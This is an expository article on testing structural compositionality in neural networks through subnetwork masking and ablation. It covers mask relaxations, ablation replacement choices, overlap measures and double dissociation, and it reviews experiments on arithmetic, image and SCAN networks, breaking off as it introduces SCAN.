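# Subnetwork Masking and Ablation as Tests of Structural Compositionality in Neural Networks

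## What structural compositionality is, and why behaviour alone does not reveal it

A neural network is structurally compositional if it solves each part of a task in a separable portion of the network and combines the results into the full answer. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced the term. A network can instead learn the whole task as one pattern, with no portion that handles only one part. Both kinds of network can give the same answers, so researchers have to look inside to tell them apart. They pick out a candidate portion, called a subnetwork, and switch off everything else to see what it can do alone. Then they switch off only the subnetwork, which is called ablation, to see what the rest of the network can no longer do.

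### Networks, weights and data

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. In the usual arrangement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes, input units hold the raw data, such as the brightness of every point in a picture. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the value of each unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function f to the total, such as one that sets the total to zero below some threshold. A unit with incoming values a₁, …, aₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ therefore has the activation f(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ). That value passes to the following layer, and the process repeats through the middle, or "hidden", layers to the output units, whose values are the network's result. Since all the units do nearly the same calculation,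 what a network can do depends mostly on its weights.

A program sets the network's weights through training, starting from random values. It uses a training set, which is a large collection of examples with the right answers attached. For each example, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats this step many times. Researchers then try the network on test data, which are examples that were not used in training, to find out whether it has learned something more general than the training answers.

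The training program compares outputs and has no instructions about which units should do which job. When training ends, the network's method is a long list of unlabelled numbers.

Suppose that a network learns to name coloured shapes from pictures of red circles, red squares and blue squares. More pictures of those three kinds make an easy test. Pictures of blue circles make a harder one, because the training set contained blue things and circles but never the two together. Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts, whereas structural compositionality is a property of the machinery that produces the network's answers.

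### The dispute over connectionist networks

The idea of compositionality comes from the study of language, where it means that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). The principle also applies to other kinds of representation. A no-left-turn sign, for example, consists of a red ring, a diagonal bar and a bent arrow, each of which appears on other signs with roughly the same meaning. For a mind or a network, the question is whether the internal state that represents "blue circle" has one part for blue and another for circle. Lepori and colleagues count the representation as compositional if the system can represent blue independently of circle, and vice versa. A system that stored every coloured shape as a single picture might recognize blue circles reliably,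 but no part of it would represent blue.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks, as neural networks used to model the mind were then called, lack this kind of structure. They started from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language by memorizing a phrase book, which can leave gaps that no native speaker has. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, as sentences do, we would expect no such gaps.

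They held that there is no reason to expect it in a network. A network might have a node that stands for "A and B" and a connection from it to another node that stands for "A". The first node's label contains the letter A, but the node does not contain the second node. The two are only connected, and the network would run the same way under different labels. So a network that can infer "A" from "A and B" cannot necessarily infer it from "A and B and C".

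Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that networks can realize almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, so their challenge was not about whether networks can perform. They also granted that one could build a symbol-processing machine out of network parts. In that case, they said, the network would be a description of the hardware, and the symbols would still explain the behaviour. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) insist that the original question was what explains systematic behaviour, and that correct answers alone do not explain it.

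Two kinds of reply followed. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky agreed that networks are not systematic by default, and designed networks with built-in constituents, using a mathematical product that binds each filler ("John") to a role ("the one who loves"). The other reply is that ordinary networks may learn compositional structure from their training data, without built-in symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) defend a modern version of this reply in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They argue that current networks combine ideas and extend patterns about as well as people do when both are judged by the same standards, so these abilities no longer count as evidence for symbols in the human mind.

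All of that leaves open how the networks do it. Griffiths and colleagues warn that behaviour consistent with a logical rule may come from a mechanism that only approximates the rule, and they call for more study of how networks work inside. An earlier review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), took a position between the two camps, arguing that deep networks make subtle generalizations that depend on grammar but do not rely on systematic compositional rules to make them. Test scores are a poor way to choose between these views because both sides can accept the same scores.

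### Good structure with wrong answers, and the reverse

A network can behave correctly on new combinations without having separable internal parts, or have separable parts and still fail on new combinations.

Lepori and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a system that computes explicitly with probabilities, to illustrate how a compositional system can still misidentify an object. The network is compositional by definition because it represents shape and colour as distinct properties and combines them. But it also has a prior, a probability for each colour before any evidence comes in, and this prior strongly favours red. As an invented example, suppose the prior is 95 percent for red and 5 percent for blue, and a dim picture of a blue circle favours blue over red by ten to one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by evidence, which gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for red and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for blue, so the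 probability of red is about 66 percent. The network identifies the shape correctly but labels the blue circle a red circle.

The system has a separate notion of blue, but the prior outweighed it. Someone who saw only the answers would see the system fail on a new combination and might conclude that it had no such notion. People can be misread in the same way. Goodale and Mascarenhas remark that a person who had a bad experience with someone named Bill might react oddly to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", but we would learn little from that reaction about the person's grasp of English.

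The point also does not depend on noise or bias. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that compositional representations do not guarantee systematic behaviour, even in a classical symbol system. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the simple case of a grammar with separate symbols for a, b and c, and a rule that only a may come first. This grammar cannot express half of what its symbols would otherwise allow. They regard it as contrived, which is a fair reply for a theory of the human mind. The reply is weaker for a trained network, because nothing requires its weights to implement an elegant grammar.

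Conversely, a system can give correct answers without having separable parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four covers every combination, and no entry has a part that stands for a. One objection is that a list handles only what someone has put on it, so a network that gets a combination right that never occurred in training must have worked with the parts.

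*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes tasks in which the same training data permit either a compositional solution or a memorised list. In one, an agent has to find its way to one of eight objects, given the object's size, shape and colour, each with two possible values, and a position number unique to that object. The agent can work out the turns from the three features or from the position number alone, and its behaviour on the training data would not show which it used. But a network that learned from the features in isolation would need only three suitably different examples, while one that relied on the position numbers would have to see all eight objects. Success on unseen objects is therefore some evidence against a pure list.

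Such behaviour is still not evidence of separable parts. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every possible input, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The values of the hidden units, however, can change greatly.

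A small example shows how this affects ablation. Let the inputs be b, which is 1 for a blue object and 0 otherwise, and c, which is 1 for a circle and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden units and must output both b and c. In the first version, one hidden unit carries b and the other carries c. In the second, the first hidden unit carries the sum b + c and the other carries the difference b − c. The output layer recovers b as ½(b + c) + ½(b − c) and c as ½(b + c) − ½(b − c). No behavioural test can distinguish these two networks. If we switch off the first hidden unit in each, the first network loses colour and keeps shape. The second gets both wrong for a blue square, because it outputs ½ for blue and −½ for circle instead of 1 and 0.

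Even if training favours tidy solutions, such as those with the smallest weights, that does not fully determine the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues show that this restriction fixes how similar the layer's responses to different inputs are, but their equations still leave the layer free to rotate. The sum-and-difference network, once rescaled, is such a rotation of the tidy one.

A mechanism like the second network's is entangled. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, use the word for functions that ought to be independent but influence each other, for example when the units that change hair colour in a generated picture also change the foliage in the background. They distinguish this from fracture, where several disconnected pieces each do the same job in a different context, like code copied and pasted into many files. They hypothesise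 that conventional training tends to produce both. If they are right, conventionally trained networks that behave correctly will commonly have entangled mechanisms.

### What the two hypotheses predict

The experiments on structural compositionality are designed to distinguish between two accounts of how a trained network solves a task. Suppose a picture follows a rule if one shape lies inside another and the two touch. Checking either condition is a subroutine, one part of the larger task. On the first account, the network has a portion that checks for inside, a portion that checks for contact, and some way of combining their results. On the second, it compares each new picture with a learned template of a picture that meets both conditions, without checking either condition separately.

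To separate the accounts, an experimenter needs pictures on which the two conditions disagree. If a shape touches another from outside, the picture breaks the rule on inside alone. If a shape floats within another without touching it, the picture breaks the rule on contact alone. The experimenter then searches for a small subnetwork that handles inside. The search uses a mask, a list of zeros and ones that says which weights to keep, and the network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Lepori and colleagues derive these predictions:

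| Operation | If the subroutines are separable | If the network uses a template |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the "inside" subnetwork | Good on pictures that depend on inside, poor on those that depend on contact | No difference between the two kinds of picture |
| Remove the "inside" subnetwork | Poor on pictures that depend on inside, contact largely intact | Equal damage to both |

Both operations are necessary. Keeping only a subnetwork tests whether it is enough for one job, and removing it tests whether the network can still do the other job. A subnetwork might pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it included units that trace the outlines of shapes, and the contact check needed the same outlines. The subnetwork could do the inside check well on its own, but removing it would ruin both checks. Lepori and colleagues therefore look for the smallest subnetwork that does the job.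 They also treat structural compositionality as a matter of degree, so a network may fall between the two columns.

A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. The experimenter has to name the subroutines in advance, so a network that divides the task into different subroutines will appear not to divide it at all. For example, the two hidden units in the sum-and-difference network do distinct jobs, but a search for one unit that handles colour and another that handles shape would find neither.

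## How a mask is trained and how a subnetwork is removed

To find the subnetwork that checks for "inside", an experimenter starts from a network that already solves the whole task and freezes its d weights, w. The experimenter then looks for the mask m, with entries m₁ to m_d, that makes this total as small as possible:

L(w ⊙ m) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_d)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a weight keeps its value where the mask is one and becomes zero where the mask is zero. L is the loss, which is lower when the masked network performs the subroutine better. The sum in brackets counts the weights kept, and λ is the penalty for each one. Lepori and colleagues compute the loss on sets of four pictures, in which the masked network has to pick the odd one out. Three pictures have one shape inside the other and the fourth does not, while whether the shapes touch varies freely.

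Without a penalty on the weights a mask keeps, nothing would push irrelevant weights out of it. The mask might keep nearly the whole network, and removing that "inside" subnetwork would then ruin the contact check too, even if the network were perfectly modular. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, warn that too low a penalty can make a network falsely appear to have no modules, while too high a penalty discards weights the task needs. They set the penalty by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until performance starts to drop, and then lowering it slightly.

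Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) measured this trade-off in *Circuit Compositions*, using a network that edits strings of symbols. They scored faithfulness, which is how closely the masked network reproduces the full network's outputs, on a scale where 1 means identical. On string copying, the mask trained with λ = 10⁻² kept 2 percent of the network's activations and had a faithfulness of 0.23. At 10⁻⁴ it kept 13 percent and faithfulness rose to 0.94, and at 10⁻⁶ it kept 30 percent and faithfulness reached 0.999. The size of the "copy" subnetwork therefore depends on how much faithfulness the experimenter is willing to give up.

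Researchers also choose the loss used to train the mask. Lepori and colleagues reward right answers, whereas Mondorf and colleagues reward agreement with the full network, including its mistakes. In one of Mondorf and colleagues' checks, the full network solved only 42 percent of examples, and the masked version reproduced its behaviour with full faithfulness. Circuit probing uses a third loss, which rewards a mask for sorting inputs by a hypothesized intermediate variable.

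### Three ways to search for a mask

Trying every mask is infeasible because d weights allow 2^d masks. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched the language model BERT, where they could mask about 42 million weights. The number of possible masks has nearly 13 million digits.

Ordinary training can't set the switches directly either, because it makes small adjustments and a switch can only be on or off. Researchers therefore use a relaxation, which replaces each switch with a quantity that can change gradually. In the three relaxations below, every weight gets a trainable score s. Training changes the scores but not the weights, and the final mask keeps the weights with high scores.

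Continuous sparsification comes from Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, who designed it for shrinking networks and trained the weights along with the scores. Lepori and colleagues apply it to a frozen network. It replaces each mask entry with

m = σ(βs), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. The number β controls how steep the rise is. Lepori and colleagues increase β from 1 to 200 over 90 passes through the training data, or about 6 percent a pass, and among the starting scores they try are 0.05 and −0.05. If two scores stayed at those values throughout, their mask entries would change as follows:

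| β | m for s = 0.05 | m for s = −0.05 | Change in m per unit change in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.25 |
| 14.1 (halfway) | 0.670 | 0.330 | 3.1 |
| 200 (end) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.009 |

At the start, both weights are at about half strength, and training can move either score across zero with little effect on the network. By the end, one weight is almost fully on and the other almost fully off, and small changes to the scores no longer matter. Starting at β = 200 would fix these choices before training could make them. The last step rounds each entry to 1 if its score is positive and to 0 if it is negative. Rounding changes almost nothing for these two scores, but a score of 0.001 would give a mask entry of 0.55, and rounding that to 1 would nearly double the weight's strength.

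For most of the training, then, the network runs with weights at partial strength, which is not a subnetwork in the strict sense. Csordás and colleagues object to masks of this kind because rescaling the weights could change the function that the network computes. They use random on-off switches instead, with a technique called the Gumbel-sigmoid. For each weight, the program draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

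g = σ((s − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

The switch b is 1 if g is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The probability that b is 1 is exactly σ(s) and does not depend on the temperature τ, which is set to 1. Each weight starts with a 90 percent chance of staying on, which corresponds to a score s of about 2.2. If the draws are U₁ = U₂ = 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio is zero, g is 0.90, and the weight stays on. If they are U₁ = 0.01 and U₂ = 0.9, g is 0.17 and the weight is turned off for that round.

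The hard cut at ½ brings back the original difficulty, since a slight change in the score usually leaves the switch where it was. The straight-through estimator gets round this by writing the switch as

b = [1(g > ½) − g]_stop + g,

where 1(g > ½) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. When the program runs the network, the two copies of g cancel and b is exactly 0 or 1. When it works out how to adjust the scores, it treats the bracket marked "stop" as a constant, so only the final g counts, and g does change smoothly with the score. The program thus computes with one function and adjusts the scores as if it had used another. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, count the resulting bias as a drawback. Csordás and colleagues answer that the masks act directly on the weights, so each path of the calculation contains at most one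 such approximation and the errors do not build up. After training they keep every weight whose probability exceeds ½. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, use the same estimator without the random draws.

Louizos and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the hard concrete distribution, which Cao and colleagues adopted for subnetwork probing, their name for searching a trained network for a subnetwork that performs a chosen task. The program draws one random number U for each mask entry and computes

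c = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + s) / τ), then m = min(1, max(0, 1.2c − 0.1)).

The random term follows the same distribution as the one in the Gumbel-sigmoid, but the second formula stretches the range of c from 0–1 to −0.1–1.1 and then clips the result to 0–1. A draw of c = 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to 0, while c = 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1. Draws between about 0.08 and 0.92 keep the weight at partial strength. With s = 0 and τ = 0.5, a little under half of all draws land exactly on 0 or 1, and the rest provide the slope that training needs. The size penalty for each entry is proportional to its probability of not being zero, σ(s + τ log 11), which is 0.77 in this example. Cao and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half, and then hold it fixed, so that training can work on the task before the penalty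 forces weights out.

Savarese and colleagues argue against both random methods because random switches can make the same input give very different outputs from one run to the next, and because the final fixed mask may behave differently from the random masks used in training. Their own method did better in their comparisons, which is why Lepori and colleagues chose it. But the network weights in those comparisons were still being trained, so the results are weaker evidence about networks with frozen weights.

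None of the methods guarantees a small subnetwork. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used the hard concrete distribution in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, and their masks kept roughly 50 to 70 percent of the weights in each layer. Pruning removed only about 13 and 33 percent of the weights in the two navigation networks that Liu and colleagues studied.

### Weights, neurons or activations

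A mask can have a separate entry for each weight, or all the weights attached to a neuron or in a layer's matrix can share an entry, so that they are kept or removed together. In BERT, Cao and colleagues could use 72 entries for matrices, about 55,000 for neurons or 42 million for single weights. Finer masks can separate two functions that share a matrix, but they also give training far more ways to build a function the network did not already have. Training a mask can produce some performance even in an untrained network with random weights.

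Csordás and colleagues argue for masking single weights rather than whole neurons. They hold that the weights do the computing, and that a neuron may be a mere "wire" that carries results from different computations at different times. Their example is the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory between steps. Certain units control what goes into the memory, and both the current input and the stored state can drive these units through separate weights. A neuron mask has to keep or remove both routes together.

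A weight mask can perfectly split the sum-and-difference network from the previous section, but a neuron mask cannot, because the hidden units carry b + c and b − c. Four of the network's eight weights lead from b (blue) through the hidden units to the colour output, and the other four lead from c (circle) to the shape output. If we keep only the colour weights, both hidden units carry b, and the colour output is ½b + ½b = b, which is correct. If we keep only the shape weights, the hidden units carry c and −c, and the shape output is ½c + ½c = c, which is also correct.

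Whether that makes the network modular depends on what one wants to know. The routes through it are separate, but no hidden unit represents colour or shape, and someone studying representations could fairly object that the weight mask does not show this. The clean split also requires hidden units that only add their inputs. If they set negative totals to zero, the value −c would be lost and the shape route would no longer work alone.

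Lepori and colleagues mask weights but not biases, the constants that units add to the weighted sum of their inputs. A unit can still output a constant value after losing all its incoming weights.

The third option is to mask activations, the values that units pass on. Mondorf and colleagues do this in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They give a separate mask entry to each output value of the attention modules, which move information between positions in a sequence, and of the feed-forward modules, which process each position separately. An activation mask cannot keep one of a unit's incoming connections and drop another, so it cannot separate functions that share a unit. However, it lets the experimenter choose the value that replaces a removed activation.

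### What takes the place of the removed part

For a weight mask, removal is simple. The experimenter inverts the mask, turning ones into zeros and zeros into ones, and runs the ablated model with weights w ⊙ (1 − m). Every removed weight becomes zero. For activations, an entry with natural value z becomes

m·z + (1 − m)·z̃,

where z̃ is the replacement. The same formula applies when the experimenter keeps a subnetwork and ablates everything else, so the choice of z̃ affects the search for a mask as well as the later removal.

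Suppose a hidden unit has the value 10 when one shape lies inside the other and 12 when it does not, and half the pictures are of each kind. In the next layer, a value below 11 counts as evidence that one shape is inside the other, and lower values count as stronger evidence.

Zero ablation sets the unit to 0. This is meant to show what the network can do without the unit's signal, but the next layer treats 0 as overwhelming evidence for inside on every picture. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes more generally that zero can be a highly unusual value and therefore send a strong signal of its own. In a transformer the problem can spread, because every module reads from and adds to a common stream of values. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant module can disturb later modules that matter, and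 reports that zero ablation required larger subnetworks to maintain good performance.

Mean ablation sets the unit to its average, here 11, which favours neither answer. This tests how well the network does with the unit's typical value in place of its value for this picture. The result depends on which examples are averaged. Mondorf and colleagues average over examples of a single task, such as copying, so a unit that is always on during copying stays on after its "removal". The ablation removes the information that distinguishes one copying example from another, but not the information that the task is copying.

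Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with its value on another picture chosen at random. The new value is always a natural one, 10 or 12, but it points to the wrong answer half the time. Counterfactual ablation instead takes the value from an input that differs from the original only in the respect under study. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the other input would have the same wording with different names. This tests whether the unit carries information about the names in particular. The method requires a suitable matching input for every original, and the matching input may still contain some of the information the experimenter meant to withhold.

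Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement introduces false information, as when a zero means "certainly inside". Only deletion shows what the component contributed. To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that gives the lowest average loss as the replacement. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

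Li and Janson then measured damage in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as using the mean. By their reasoning, most of the damage that the usual methods measured came from spoofing. These figures are for whole modules and attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module, so they can't be assumed to hold for masks on single weights. But they are a reason to distrust the size of a performance drop after ablation when it is taken alone. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the best constant may still convey false information, since a component may have no neutral value.

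Even a replacement made of natural values can put the network in an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple case. Suppose the natural states of two hidden units fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first unit's value from the first state and the second unit's value from the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. A similar result holds for nearly every shape of region except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes.

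Such a state may be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the hidden values h by a matrix W, and the disturbance v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. But the disturbance can also activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues stress that this pathway may produce the behaviour that the experimenter predicted, in which case the test seems to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in normal use.

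Lepori and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their image networks, which normally rescale activations with averages recorded during training. Averages from the full network do not fit a subnetwork, so the researchers replaced this step with one that computes fresh averages for each image.

The choice of replacement can change which subnetwork the search finds. Mondorf and colleagues trained masks for the same tasks with zero ablation and with mean ablation, and obtained notably different sets of activations, even when the zero-ablated subnetwork was highly faithful. A claim that certain units "are" the copy subnetwork should therefore specify the type of ablation.

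### Measuring overlap

The simplest way to compare the masks for two tasks is to count the weights they share. Intersection over union (IoU) divides that count by the number of weights in at least one of the subnetworks. Intersection over minimum divides it by the size of the smaller subnetwork. Suppose one mask keeps 100 weights, another keeps 400, and they share 80. The union has 100 + 400 − 80 = 420 weights, so IoU is 80/420, or 0.19, while intersection over minimum is 80/100, or 0.80. The high intersection over minimum shows that most of the smaller subnetwork lies within the larger, even though the low IoU suggests that the two are separate. If the larger subnetwork contained all of the smaller one, intersection over minimum would be 1 regardless of the larger one's size.

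Both measures need a baseline. Two independent random masks that each keep 10 percent of the weights have an expected IoU of about 0.05. If each keeps 60 percent, as Kumon and Yanaka's masks roughly do, the expected IoU is 0.43. Repeated searches for the same task should ideally find the same weights. Csordás and colleagues tested this in small image classifiers and found an average IoU of 0.93. They point out that a network with several ways of doing the same task would score lower, because each search might find a different one.

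Overlap can also vary between layers. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), which describes a software library for training masks, shows that subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a two-layer transformer overlap more in the first layer than in the second. A single overlap figure for the whole network would not show this difference.

Csordás and colleagues avoid relying on overlap between subnetworks where they can, because nobody knows how much weight sharing to expect in a modular network, and the amount changes with the network's size. They prefer to remove weights and measure what the network can no longer do.

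### Double dissociation

Removing subnetwork A may ruin task A and leave task B intact simply because task A is easier to disrupt, in which case almost any damage of that size would ruin task A first. The spoofing described above could produce the same pattern if task A were more sensitive to unusual activations. The result alone therefore doesn't show that subnetwork A performs task A and the rest of the network performs task B.

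Experimenters can address this problem with a double dissociation, a method from the study of brain injuries. They also remove subnetwork B and check that the network fails at task B but can still do task A. If task A failed before only because it is more fragile, it should fail again. General damage can explain either result alone but does not easily explain both.

Csordás and colleagues provide a clear example. They trained a network to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The pairs had separate input and output units. After training a mask for each sum, they inverted the masks and measured accuracy, averaged over ten runs:

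| | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 100% |
| Subnetwork for a + b removed | 20% | 94% |
| Subnetwork for c + d removed | 92% | 21% |

Part of this separation is unavoidable because the two sums use different inputs and outputs, and cutting off a sum's inputs will ruin it. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test with removals only in the hidden layers. Accuracy fell to 7 or 8 percent on the targeted sum and to about 62 percent on the other. The separation still appears in both directions, but it is less clean.

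Inverting a mask works well only when the two subnetworks share no important weights. If both sums relied on the same few weights, removing either subnetwork would ruin both, even if each had thousands of unshared weights. An experimenter who suspects this can remove only the weights that belong to A but not B. Redundancy can also hide what a subnetwork does. If the network has a second copy of a subroutine, removing one copy may do no visible harm, so the removed subnetwork will seem to have done nothing even though it performed the subroutine.

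## Arithmetic and command-translation networks: separate modules, little reuse

The network that adds two pairs of numbers, described in the previous section, comes from the study in which Csordás and colleagues introduced trained masks as a test for modules. Earlier methods grouped units that were strongly connected or responded alike, which left open what each group does. Csordás and colleagues started from a function, such as addition, and searched for the weights that perform it. They wanted to know whether ordinary networks show specialization, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights wherever the same function is required.

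Specialization gives a network separate parts to combine, and training that changes the weights for one function doesn't change the others. Reuse makes learning more efficient, since every example that involves a function helps to train the same weights. Csordás and colleagues illustrate this with the expressions a × b and (c + d) × e, where a, b, c and d come from the same range. If that range is 0 to 9, c + d can be as high as 18. A network with a single multiplier learns to multiply numbers up to 18 from the second expression, and could then compute a × b for a = 15 without training on such a case. A network with two multipliers has to learn each one from its own examples.

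For this reason they hold that correct behaviour on new combinations requires reuse. But they also point out that a network can combine modules correctly while keeping a separate copy of a module for each place that needs it. Such a network could still be structurally compositional, but it would probably fail on some new combinations, because a copy that never received certain inputs in training had no chance to learn them.

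A network's layout can favour or discourage weight sharing. Two functions that use the same input and output units start with some weights in common, unlike two functions with separate units. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested for specialization with shared units and for reuse with separate ones, so that the layout discouraged the property they were testing for.

### Addition and multiplication

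To test for specialization, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result, so 75 + 85 gives 60 and 43 × 25 gives 75. Two extra input units indicated the operation. The researchers tried an LSTM and a feedforward network, in which values pass once from input to output. Once a network was nearly perfect, they froze its weights and trained one mask on addition problems and another on multiplication problems.

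In both networks, the two subnetworks shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the hidden layers, which Csordás and colleagues interpreted as some bias towards specialization. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which limits what the overlap figures can show. Even if the multiplication subnetwork had contained every addition weight, their IoU would have been only 1/3.8, or 0.26.

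A more informative test gives a subnetwork problems that call for the other operation. *Systematic Generalization in Connectionist Models* (Csordás, 2023) reports that the feedforward network, with only its addition weights, gave the sum on 99 percent of multiplication problems. With only its multiplication weights, it gave the product on 98 percent of addition problems. Each subnetwork performed its own operation and ignored the units that indicated the other. The LSTM's addition subnetwork gave the sum on only 21 percent of multiplication problems, and 75 percent of its answers were neither the sum nor the product. The two operations seem to be more intertwined in the LSTM.

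The networks did much worse when the researchers removed these subnetworks and tested what was left:

| Network | Subnetwork removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 1% | 2% |

Only one of the four removals left the other operation mostly working, so neither network shows a double dissociation. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the many weights that both operations share, especially near the inputs and outputs, and describe the separation as limited. The study's conclusion that typical networks specialize is therefore based mainly on how well each subnetwork performs alone and on the lower overlap in the hidden layers. Lepori and colleagues later also required that one operation still work after the other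 is removed, a test the LSTM fails completely.

### The same sum twice

The reuse test used the two sums from the previous section, a + b and c + d. Both add numbers from the same range, so one adder could compute both if the network routed each pair to it. One adder cannot process both pairs at once, so Csordás and colleagues ran the feedforward network once for each pair, with the other pair set to zero. One version of the LSTM received both pairs for six steps and could process them in any order. Another received the first pair for three steps and then the second for three steps.

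In the feedforward network, as the previous section showed, c + d stayed at 94 percent after the researchers removed the subnetwork for a + b, and the reverse removal gave a similar result. The LSTM's figures are even more clear-cut:

| Network | Subnetwork removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, both pairs together | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | c + d | 99% | 2% |
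| LSTM, one pair at a time | a + b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | c + d | 99% | 3% |

The network could still compute c + d after the subnetwork for a + b was removed, so it must have learned addition twice, in different weights. If it had a single adder, the mask for a + b would have had to include it, and removing that subnetwork would have ruined c + d as well. Consistent with this, the two masks overlapped little. Separate modules would be a good result for two different functions, but here both do the same thing. Comparing the two experiments, Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike.

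A method that tended to miss shared weights would also find little overlap between the masks. To check for this, the researchers took a trained feedforward network and copied the input and output weights for one pair of numbers over those for the other, so that the hidden layers received the same signals from either pair. The two masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers. The check also showed that a network of the same size and shape can use one adder for both sums, although ordinary training did not lead to that solution.

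However, removing a sum's weights from the hidden layers while leaving the input and output layers whole left accuracy at around 90 percent on both sums, including the targeted one. (The stricter hidden-layer test in the previous section also trimmed the input and output layers, using a mask for the whole task.) The hidden layers thus seem to contain several subnetworks that can add. The two sums probably don't share a pool of these adders from which the two masks merely picked different ones. In the network with copied weights, everything in the hidden layers served both pairs, and the two searches still settled on nearly the same weights.

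### Digits and photographs

Csordás and colleagues found little reuse in image networks either. They made eleven tasks from the MNIST handwritten digits by rearranging the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. A new first layer can undo the rearrangement, so the later layers could be reused unchanged. The researchers trained one network on the tasks in turn, froze the weights that each task used, and provided a new first layer every time. While unused weights were available, a new task shared less than 20 percent of its weights in the later layers with earlier tasks. Sharing rose only when the network ran out of free weights, or when the researchers initialized each mask to strongly favor weights already in use.

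They also tested networks that sort small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. For each class, they trained a mask on the other nine. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small network and by almost 100 percent in a 110-layer one, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. When the mask removed the weights specific to airplanes, the network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

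Csordás and colleagues infer that each class depends heavily on weights that no other class uses. This may overstate the case, because when a mask is trained without airplanes, keeping a weight that makes the answer "airplane" more likely does not improve accuracy and may reduce it. The same problem is more serious in their experiment on new combinations.

### Testing commands that the mask never needed

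SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), is a task in which a network translates commands into moves, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Different divisions of the data into training and test sets, called splits, test different kinds of generalization. In the "add jump" split, "jump" appears only by itself in the training set but in combination with other words in the test set. In the "length" split, the test examples are longer than the training examples. Networks trained on these splits usually do badly on the test sets.

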